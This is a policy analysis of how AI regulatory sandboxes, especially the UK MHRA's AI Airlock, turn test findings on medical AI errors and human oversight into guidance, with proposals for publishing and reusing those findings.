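The draft regulations fail the condition on origin, at least for the basic idea. In October 2023, six months before the Airlock opened, the MHRA and its American and Canadian counterparts published joint principles under which change control plans should be focused, bounded and based on evidence. The Airlock's report likewise favours plans that are "appropriately bounded, evidence-linked". The Airlock added a detailed account of how such a plan could operate for a real product.

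The Airlock's findings reached the people advising on new rules. The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare on 26 September 2025. A month later, the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) reported that the pilot's findings were already going to the Commission. The Commission's report on the evidence behind the recommendations has a chapter on the Airlock.

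The effect of the findings is less clear. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. According to a health technology news site's summary, HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission called for the MHRA to provide clear ways of managing and authorising changes in advance. This agrees with the Airlock's advice, but also with the 2023 principles. The Commission had many other sources. The press release for the report, MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), refers to evidence from more than 12,000 people and does not mention the Airlock.

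The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, less than four weeks later. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) sets out initial priorities and next steps, but these are not yet rules that manufacturers can follow. On the same day, the MHRA published *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026). The government's website classifies this page as guidance, but it describes what the recommendations could change, and the rules themselves are still to come. The UK does not yet appear to have formal guidance on change control plans that draws on the Airlock.

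### Monitoring the people who check the software

The other recommendation concerns human oversight. In the Airlock's pilot, trainees in Glasgow agreed with an X-ray program more often over time, though the test could not show why. In its second-phase report, the MHRA warns that users may check a program less carefully once they are used to it being right, so a safeguard that worked at launch can weaken. The MHRA recommends guidance on how to show that human oversight is meaningful and how to notice when it no longer is. It also says that manufacturers should monitor oversight after launch and that approved bodies should consider it when they assess a product.

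This would add to the text of the UK's device regulations, which date from 2002. The general idea predates the Airlock, though. In 2021 the same three regulators told developers to judge how well a person and an AI system perform together, and psychologists had studied over-reliance on automation for decades before that. The Airlock's more distinctive advice is to keep measuring the human check after the product is in use.

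Only some of that appears in the Commission's report. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), by the body that investigates patient safety incidents in England, welcomes a recommendation that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors, meaning how people actually use equipment. HSSIB says the guidance would cover development, design and testing, all of which normally come before launch. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI devices in use. That could include monitoring the people who check the devices' output, but a hospital could also monitor a program's error rate for years without noticing that its doctors had stopped reading the output.

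Sandbox participants can also take lessons directly to policymakers. The MHRA's announcement of the Commission's report included supportive statements from two companies in the Airlock pilot, Philips and Newton's Tree. The chief executive of Newton's Tree said that, in the company's experience, a system's performance can change once it is in routine use. But Newton's Tree sells software for monitoring AI, so it would have had good reason to support this recommendation even if it had never joined a sandbox.

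### Guidance on note-taking software

The MHRA has issued guidance on at least one subject that the Airlock examined. TORTUS joined the second phase partly to find out when note-taking software goes beyond documentation and starts to influence clinical decisions. One difficult case was software that suggests diagnostic codes.

The guidance, published around the time of the Commission's report, answers much of this question. HTN reports that products intended solely to transcribe or summarise conversations, draft letters, or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not regulated as medical devices. Some other products of this kind are regulated as devices. The guidance adds detail to the law and is addressed to the whole market.

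The Airlock may have influenced the answer, but the MHRA had already planned to address the subject. The Commission's remit, set out in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, includes advice on interim guidance for urgent areas of uncertainty, such as this type of software. The MHRA set that remit months before TORTUS's results came out.

The safety findings made less progress towards guidance and law. TORTUS found a potentially risky statement in a fifth of real notes, even with both of its safeguards on. If a product is not a medical device, the MHRA cannot use device law to make the manufacturer measure that rate. The MHRA's guidance recommends that users consider carefully what information and practices they need for safe deployment, but a hospital that wants to know what could go wrong, and how often, would still have to find the TORTUS case study itself.

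The MHRA recognises this gap. One of its four main recommendations from the second phase is that manufacturers, hospitals and other organisations consider how to make such products safe and accountable when device law applies weakly or not at all, but no particular organisation has to act on it.

The third phase has more money and a clearer task. According to MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care will provide £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029 (£3.6 million in total), and the phase aims partly to turn the Airlock's insights into "clear, actionable regulatory guidance". Applications opened on the day of the government's response. That paper and the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) both describe a focus on monitoring products after sale and managing them safely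 as they change, so the phase could take up the two recommendations again. The MHRA also expects the Commission's advice to shape the phase. Because the Commission received the Airlock's findings, those findings have partly led to instructions for more sandbox work.

### Older health schemes in Singapore, the United States and England

Singapore moved from a sandbox to binding rules for telemedicine. Its Ministry of Health opened the sandbox in April 2018. The licensing law at the time was written for clinics with premises and did not easily cover doctors who saw patients by video. In June 2023, the ministry began licensing remote consultations under a new Healthcare Services Act. The rules bind every provider, and in December 2024 the ministry revoked the licence of one clinic, MaNaDr, after finding a very large number of video consultations that had lasted a minute or less.

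Singapore's rules therefore meet the condition about outsiders better than the Spanish or British guidance does, but their origin is harder to establish. The country had national telemedicine guidelines in 2015, and the ministry consulted the public on the new licensing law a few months before it opened the sandbox. Officials have described the sandbox as a way to understand the risks and develop safeguards with the industry, which is plausible. They may have learned a great deal from it, but there appears to be no public report on each provider's test, so an outsider cannot match a particular rule to a particular finding.

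The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) documented its scheme much better, although the scheme produced no new route to market. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Roche and Samsung, for a pilot of software "precertification". The FDA would assess how well each company made and monitored software in general, and those that did well would get a shorter review of each product. The pilot was close to a sandbox, although the FDA did not call it one.

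In September 2022 the FDA published its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, which concluded that the approach was not practical under existing law and that Congress would have to change the law first. The FDA had been able to try the idea only within its ordinary approval routes, and too few suitable products had come forward. Other regulators can learn from this before starting a similar pilot. Software companies outside the pilot got no new guidance, and they can learn little from the report about how medical software fails because it is about how to regulate.

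One related idea did become law. In 2019 an FDA discussion paper combined precertification's focus on a company's general quality with plans for future changes to AI devices. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to approve such plans in advance, and the joint principles of 2023 followed. The Airlock later tested the same idea in Britain. The idea does not seem to have come from the nine companies' tests, because the discussion paper came out while the pilot was still at an early stage.

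England's Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals, doctors' surgeries and care homes, ran a small sandbox and published reports from it in early 2020. One was about digital triage, Tarnside's field, and another was about machine learning in diagnostic services. The CQC regulates care providers and leaves devices to the MHRA, so the work dealt mainly with what good care looks like when a service uses such tools, and with which providers have to register. The 2014 registration rules mention triage by telephone and "electronic mail", wording that doesn't fit apps well.

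The CQC published these reports quickly and for a wide audience, but they were not rules. In 2025 it published advice for doctors' surgeries on what its inspectors look for when a practice uses AI. Much of this advice refers surgeries to NHS clinical safety standards that are older than the sandbox. A surgery thinking of buying Tarnside's tool would find the advice useful, but it has no obvious connection to the tests of 2019 and 2020.

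### The FCA's AI Live Testing

In finance, the FCA has started a scheme that could produce the kind of evidence it rarely published from its original sandbox. It proposed the scheme, AI Live Testing, in April 2025 for firms ready to use an AI system in the market. In December 2025 it named the first group, which includes the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Firms discuss with the FCA how to test and monitor their systems, and a specialist company, Advai, provides technical help. Some of these firms have millions of customers, unlike the sandbox's early participants, so even rare errors might show up.

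So far, the FCA has mainly published explanations of how the scheme works and what firms wanted from it. It has promised to evaluate the scheme and share what it learns. No error rates or other test results from these firms appear to be public yet, and the FCA's confidentiality duties will make it hard to publish any that identify a firm.

The FCA has also said that it does not plan special rules for AI, because its existing rules require firms to treat customers well. Anything new would therefore have to come through guidance or examples of good and poor practice. These can still be effective. For instance, an existing rule may require banks to avoid foreseeable harm. If a published example showed that a certain kind of chatbot often gives wrong answers to customers in debt, other banks would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen the problem.

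### How long the path takes

The table starts the clock when each scheme began, because the dates of individual tests are often not public.

| Scheme | Time to general guidance or rules | Where the path breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's AI sandbox | 8 months | Officials drafted guides before the tests; results from real systems are missing |
| AI Airlock, planned changes | Draft regulations after about 2 years; no guidance after 32 months | The basic idea is older; detailed findings await guidance |
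| AI Airlock, human oversight | No guidance after 32 months | The government has accepted related recommendations but not yet turned them into instructions |
| Singapore's telemedicine sandbox | 5 years and 2 months | No public record links tests to rules |
| FDA precertification | None; final report after 5 years | The law did not allow the new approach |
| CQC sandbox | About 6 years, if the 2025 advice counts | No clear link between the reports and the advice |
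| FCA AI Live Testing | None after about a year | Evaluation still to come |

Spain was fastest because it drafted guidance first and then used the sandbox to correct it. A regulator that works in this order can publish within a year, but the guidance will mostly contain what officials already knew. The Airlock started with products and learned much more about how they fail, but its findings then had to pass through a programme report, a commission and a government response. Singapore also needed a new act of parliament.

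A long delay harms safety findings more than legal ones. A hallucination rate describes one version of one product, and the language models tested in the Airlock's pilot in 2024 and early 2025 are already several generations old. By the time guidance appears, the figures will be out of date, although the methods for producing them may not be.

### Would the regulators have written it anyway?

A sceptic could accept every document above and still argue that the sandboxes changed nothing. Regulators choose sandbox subjects that already worry them and tend to write guidance about the same subjects, so the same earlier concern could have led to both.

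There is good evidence for this in the MHRA's case. The agency started a programme to reform the regulation of medical software and AI in 2021. MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the government's response to an advisory council, committed that programme to producing guidance on bias, on whether results hold for other groups of patients, and on other AI questions. The Airlock's own summary of a pilot workshop, MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report*, describes gaps in the device regulations and names the older programme as one of the efforts to fill them. Spain's officials were also able to draft guides before their sandbox opened.

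The argument is weaker than it looks, because planning guidance does not determine its content or publication date. The MHRA had been planning AI guidance for years when the Airlock's participants complained that they still lacked it. A sandbox might speed up the work by giving officials real cases to discuss. It might also stop them from publishing advice that nobody can follow, as one probably did to some extent in Spain. Neither effect would pass the three-part test, which requires new content.

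New content in guidance is still the best available evidence that a sandbox influenced it, and more specific content is stronger evidence. To illustrate with invented probabilities, a regulator might tell developers to "monitor human oversight" 80% of the time without a sandbox and 90% of the time after one. Someone who began with even odds that the sandbox had influenced the guidance would be only 53% sure after finding that sentence. An instruction to test triage tools on messages from patients over 75 who are having heart attacks but do not mention chest pain might appear 1% of the time without Tarnside's sandbox and 30% of the time after it. Finding that instruction would make the same person 97% sure.

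Most of the advice these schemes have made public resembles the first sentence. The Airlock also has findings like the second, such as NHS England's use of the same thresholds to monitor its tool and to block a planned update. The February 2026 workshop described in MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* also ended with suggestions to the MHRA on planned changes and monitoring. If the MHRA's eventual guidance tells every manufacturer to connect planned changes and monitoring the way NHS England did, there will be a strong case that the Airlock changed the guidance.

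## Design choices that would make findings reusable

The AI Airlock's case studies include error rates, but a hospital has to know where to look for them, and the ICO's exit reports contain almost none. The two regulators lose findings at different steps, so they need different remedies. Officials, academics and industry groups have proposed remedies for every step, but hardly anyone has tested them in a sandbox. Some of the best evidence comes from two older systems for sharing unfavourable information, one in medicine and one in aviation.

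### Planning tests that others can learn from

A sandbox is more likely to produce safety knowledge if the firm and the regulator decide before the test which harm they are looking for and how they will count it. In the CybeRights Center's note, contributors say that every applicant should name the specific issue its project will test, and that authorities should fix the procedure and expected outputs in advance. The EU's draft rules would also require each sandbox plan to set out objectives and methods, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*.

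Medical research suggests that registering a trial's main measure in advance matters a great deal. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers did not register their main measure in advance, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials, which did register it. Other changes may explain part of the fall, but researchers who choose a measure after seeing the data can often find one that shows a benefit.

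Planning takes some of a statistician's time and delays the start. A firm with a plan can still record the unexpected problems that a sandbox is partly meant to reveal. It only has to label them as unplanned, so that the next developer knows to test them again.

Findings are easier to generalise when a group of firms works on the same problem. If five triage firms test their models on older patients' messages and four of the models miss heart attacks, the regulator has good grounds to warn the whole industry. Airlock participants asked for groups of this kind, and the FCA plans more of them. *Learning from Practice* (2025), from the industry-backed Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), also favours narrowly themed groups when a regulator wants to refine its position on a particular question. The Airlock has already benefited from an overlap between Philips's and NHS England's work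 on automatic judges.

When a regulator chooses a theme, firms outside it may have to wait for help. Rivals may also say little in front of each other, but they don't need to meet if each runs the same test privately and the regulator combines the results. Grouping firms also makes redaction more effective, because readers can't easily tell which firm a finding came from.

Repeating a test at a second site shows whether a finding holds elsewhere. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test of a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The health records company Epic made the system, and hundreds of American hospitals were using it. Epic had reported that when one patient developed sepsis and another did not, its model gave the first a higher score 76%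 to 83% of the time. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the figure was 63%, and the system missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

A second site also needs enough cases. If Tarnside's model, which misplaced 9 of 60 unusual heart messages, misplaced only 3 of 60 at another surgery, chance could still explain the difference. The firm would need about 140 such messages from each site to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between error rates of 15% and 5%. Few small firms could afford that, and the delay might lose them customers. Regulators could reserve repeat tests for findings they intend to base guidance on, and pay for the tests themselves, since other firms and their customers would get most of the benefit.

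### Recording failures and letting others check them

A common template for exit reports would be an easy way to fix how sandboxes record their findings. The CybeRights Center's contributors want every report to list the legal questions tested, the evidence, the safeguards, the failures, the unresolved issues and any guidance that applies more widely. They also want each case classified by the type of organisation, data, model and purpose, so that readers don't overgeneralise.

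Firms may fill in the boxes with empty phrases. A template can make this harder by requiring either a number or one of three explanations, "not measured", "test unfinished" or "withheld". With that requirement, readers of the ICO's report on West Yorkshire Police would have known why the accuracy figures were missing.

Recorded figures are more useful if someone other than the firm can check them. The CybeRights Center's contributors suggest trusted intermediaries and non-disclosure agreements. BILETA (2026), an association of technology law academics in Britain and Ireland, wants legal protection for researchers who attack high-risk models to find their weaknesses.

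Face recognition software already undergoes outside testing. Developers send finished software, without disclosing its source code, to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs it on images the developers have never seen. In 2019 the institute published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often in some ethnic groups than in others. Onfido's exit report had no comparable figures.

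Such a service is expensive to run, and medical data add a privacy problem because patients have not agreed to let strangers read their messages. A regulator or hospital could keep the messages on its own computers and run the models there, so that outsiders saw only the scores. In the EU, the authority would have to plan for this from the start because of the AI Act's rule on deleting data.

### Compulsory results in medicine

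Even with a good template, firms could leave out their worst results. The CybeRights Center's note recommends that authorities look for failures and document them. A stricter version would require firms to report failures as a condition of entering the sandbox.

When reporting is voluntary, unfavorable results can go unpublished or be made to look favorable. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials in the FDA's files with the versions in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. Doctors who relied on journals would have believed that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

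A US law passed in 2007 requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on a public website, usually within a year of collecting the main data. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and for 64% by the time of the study. The law allows large daily fines, but the researchers knew of none the government had imposed.

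The law therefore made many more results public, though weak enforcement left large gaps. Outsiders could measure those gaps because sponsors also have to register each trial near its start. Sandboxes could easily copy this registration requirement. A regulator would publish an entry for each planned test, listing the question, the measure and the date when results are due. Everyone could then see which results were missing, without the firm having revealed anything about its product's faults.

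Tarnside can avoid the duty to post results by not applying to the sandbox, but a drug company can't avoid it that way because it can't sell a new drug without trials. Sandbox results may also go out of date. A drug is the same substance in every hospital and every year, while a result for Tarnside's model posted a year later might describe software that nobody uses any more.

### Confidential reports in aviation

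On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their instructions and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The US aviation regulator started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It removes names and other identifying details, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. NASA puts the reports in a public, searchable database, publishes a monthly newsletter and sends alerts to organisations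 that could fix a hazard, although it can't order them to act.

By the early 2020s NASA had received about two million reports, and it says it has never exposed anyone who sent one. This is strong evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they trust whoever receives the reports. It is much harder to show how many accidents the scheme has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. NASA also warns that the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, since people choose whether to send them.

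A sandbox could borrow the idea of having firms report to a body that does not punish them. Tarnside would have to report its heart finding to an independent safety body, which would combine it with similar reports and publish a warning without naming the firm. The requirement would cover near misses, so it would apply even though the model had failed only on old messages.

Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft by the same procedures, so a report is hard to trace to its author and many other pilots can learn from it. A sandbox has perhaps a dozen participants with different products. Pilots also tend to notice when they nearly hit a mountain, whereas people may not notice a message in the wrong queue. A regulator can waive a penalty, but it can't stop Tarnside's customers from leaving or its patients from suing.

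If a sandbox punishes only firms that find a fault and conceal it, some firms will avoid looking for faults. A duty to report faults therefore works best with a test plan that requires the firm to look for them.

### Confidentiality against substantive public reports

CIPL puts more weight on confidentiality than the CybeRights Center's contributors do. CIPL belongs to the law firm Hunton, which funds it together with more than 85 companies. It says firms hesitate to join a sandbox for reasons including bad publicity, exposure to enforcement and the loss of a head start over competitors. It recommends formal confidentiality agreements and clear labels for sensitive material, so that firms will speak openly to the regulator.

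The CybeRights Center's contributors agree that firms need protection for trade secrets, but reject confidentiality as a reason to prevent scrutiny of systems that affect people's rights. Several argue that authorities should assume that an exit report will be published and decide only how. They propose a confidential technical file for regulators and a separate public report that explains how the participant identified and reduced risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

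The two positions are fairly close. CIPL also recommends publishing "exit reports or summaries", and warns that even published reports achieve little if nobody passes on the lessons. They differ mainly on the minimum a regulator should publish. CIPL would accept a summary covering several projects, such as "participants improved their models' performance for older users". The CybeRights Center's contributors would want to know what went wrong and what fixed it.

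CIPL's funders include firms that might take part in sandboxes and would benefit from discretion. Many of the CybeRights Center's contributors are academics and officials, who would gain from published findings without bearing the commercial cost. The evidence on whether openness drives firms away is limited, but it favours publication. Norway's sandbox requires openness about the regulator's assessments and still turned away about 50 applicants in its first four rounds. The Airlock attracted TORTUS, which allowed the MHRA to publish some embarrassing figures. Firms also have a lot to gain from taking part. CIPL cites ICO feedback in which participants estimated savings of up to £500,000, though that is the top of the range. However, Norway's openness mostly concerns legal advice, which is less damaging to publish than error rates.

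Writing two reports, one for the regulator and one for the public, seems the best compromise. The regulator keeps the details it needs, and the public version can leave out code, customer information and raw data. The main drawback is the extra staff time. There is also a risk, more serious than any other, that the public version becomes so vague that readers learn nothing from it. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring the public version to state the hazard, the number of cases tested, the number of failures, the remedy and the limits of the test.

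This arrangement would be stronger if the regulator published the public version by default and the firm had to justify each deletion, whereas under the AI Act a firm can block publication of its exit report without giving a reason. Some firms would probably withdraw. A regulator could find out how many by asking firms that abandoned their applications why they did so, and could offer those with the most to lose a payment or a few months' delay in publication. A delay would be hard to justify if a fault could injure people and probably exists in rival products too.

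### Getting findings to people who can use them

A published finding still has to reach the people who can use it. CIPL wants the AI Office to run a central hub for lessons from sandboxes, and Norway's evaluators suggested a register of recurring issues. The CybeRights Center's contributors propose a European repository that links each project to the relevant articles of the AI Act, with regular analyses by the AI Board. They also want a common format for lessons from elsewhere, such as public procurement, so that a hospital that finds a fault while buying software could record it in the same way.

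The repository should be indexed by hazard, type of product and group of people affected, as well as by legal article. Legal articles would suit lawyers, but a developer of triage software is more likely to search for "older patients" or "missed heart attacks". Running costs would be modest, mostly for staff to keep the entries consistent and up to date. A bigger worry is that nobody will visit, as Norway's small audience suggests. NASA addresses this problem by sending alerts as well as keeping a database. Hospitals could also ask suppliers whether they had tested for the faults listed in the repository, which would give developers a commercial reason to read it.

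Sandboxes need dedicated staff and a deadline to turn findings into guidance. The CybeRights Center's note recommends giving them an explicit mandate and funding to produce knowledge that others can use. Singapore's testing pilot released a draft guide about three months after launch, while the Airlock still has no guide on planned changes or human oversight. Singapore's task was easier because its guide explains how to test and does not interpret device law. If the MHRA reserved a fifth of the Airlock's £1.2 million a year for this work, the £240,000 might pay for three specialists.

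Sandbox rules could require the regulator, within six months of each exit report, to issue guidance, publish a provisional warning with an expiry date, or explain why the evidence was too weak for either. A deadline that only allowed guidance could push the regulator into publishing bad advice.

No sandbox appears to regularly measure whether outsiders use its findings. The CybeRights Center's contributors want authorities to judge a sandbox by the quality of its lessons as well as by how many products reach the market, and to set the criteria before it opens. A regulator could start cheaply with a survey. If 20 of 200 randomly chosen developers said they had changed a product because of a published finding, the share among all developers would probably be between 7% and 15%. Developers may exaggerate, so the regulator should ask to see the new test or the changed design.

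An experiment would be more convincing. The regulator could send half of all triage developers a written warning about heart attacks in older patients, and send the other half the same warning with a set of test messages. After six months, it would compare how many developers in each group had tested for the problem. Every developer would receive the warning, and the regulator would learn whether supplying test messages makes developers more likely to act.

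### A public record of the Glasgow finding

A public record can fit on one page. The example below uses the Airlock pilot's finding that readers in Glasgow agreed with X-ray software more often over time.

| Field | Entry | In the published report? |
|---|---|---|
| Product and setting | FAMOS, a dashboard that monitors AI tools, used with chest X-ray software in Leeds and Glasgow | Yes |
| Possible harm | Staff stop noticing the software's mistakes | Yes |
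| Measure | How often readers agreed with the software over time | Yes |
| Size of test | 8 readers, 180 reports | Yes |
| Result | Agreement rose in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds; the difference was statistically significant | Yes |
| How often readers accepted a wrong answer | | **Blank** |
| Cause | Inexperience, tiredness or a single unusual reader | Partly: the test could not separate them |
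| Remedy tested | | **Blank** |
| Result of repeating the test with other readers | | **Blank** |
| Who checked the data | Newton's Tree analysed them; Airlock staff did not see the dataset | Yes |
| Known use by other hospitals | | **Blank** |

The most important missing figure is how often readers accepted a wrong answer, and the trial was probably too small to measure it. If the software made a mistake in one report in ten, a rate chosen only for illustration, the 180 reports would contain only 18 mistakes. Newton's Tree would need about 60 mistakes early in the trial and another 60 late in it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% in the share that readers accepted. The simplest way to get that many would be to plant mistakes in old X-ray reports, as Philips did when it tested its automatic judge.

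The form would also have made it harder to overstate the result in the pilot's executive summary, because anyone filling in the field for the cause would have had to admit that the test could not determine it.

### When a rule is hard to follow

Better records of failure could also help people who want weaker rules. The CybeRights Center's contributors warn that a requirement's cost or difficulty is not by itself a reason to lower it. In their view, difficulty more often shows that firms need clearer guidance, shared facilities or better coordination between authorities. They distinguish simplification, which makes a rule clearer, from relaxation, which lowers the standard.

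Suppose a rule required every triage tool to pass a test on messages from patients over 75, and Tarnside had too few of those messages to run the test. A shared set of test messages would solve this problem without lowering the standard. Dropping the test would also solve it, but would leave those patients at risk.

Some rules cost more than they are worth, and a sandbox is a sensible place to find out which ones. But the regulator needs evidence that people are about as safe without the rule as with it, and a firm's account of its compliance costs can't provide that.

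### The UK's AI Growth Lab

The UK government's AI Growth Lab could use most of these ideas. The original proposal was for one central lab or several run by regulators, and successful pilots could have led to new guidance, legislation or exemptions, according to the law firm RPC's summary, *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*. So far, the government has opened a more limited advisory lab, beginning with legal services. It leaves every legal requirement in place (UK government, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, 2026). Four regulators support the lab. The first group will have about 10 to 12 participants for up to nine months, according to MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026), and applications closed on 27 September.

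The lab already gathers firms from one sector, so several may face the same problem. If three of them make tools that advise tenants, for example, each could count how often its tool gives the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction. The findings could also reach outsiders through the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), one of the four regulators, which is preparing its own guidance on AI.

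The lab has less to offer in return for disclosure than a sandbox that can relax rules. Participants get no funding, no protection from enforcement and no letters of comfort, according to the UK government's grant listing, *AI Growth Lab*. The government would also struggle to impose new publication duties on firms that have already applied. It could still agree a safety question and a measure with each participant before testing starts, and make publication a condition for the second group. Lawyers' confidentiality duties would prevent firms from publishing real client files, but firms could share invented cases and their error rates on them.

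The government plans much stronger powers under a future Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let it suspend or change laws for a sandbox and later seek to make the change permanent. HM Treasury promises in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) that the powers will be ready to use in 2027. The government appears not to have introduced the bill by early December 2026. If the advisory lab's first participants stay for the full nine months, their results will probably arrive too late to influence how the bill is written.

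The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes: what businesses can expect* (2026) promises to share what these sandboxes learn "transparently", but does not specify what it will publish, in how much detail or when. The process it outlines starts with identifying a law that blocks innovation, not a harm to measure. The government then decides whether to seek a permanent change before it communicates the findings, so outsiders would see the evidence only after that decision. HM Treasury also announced, on the day it promised the new powers, that ministers need not always hold public consultations, which could give outsiders even fewer chances to challenge weak evidence.

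The outline is only indicative, so the government could still publish each test's plan at the start and its results before the decision. The results may need close reading. For example, if twelve firms each served 100 customers under a relaxed rule and nobody came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 400, or 2,500 people a year in a service with a million annual customers.
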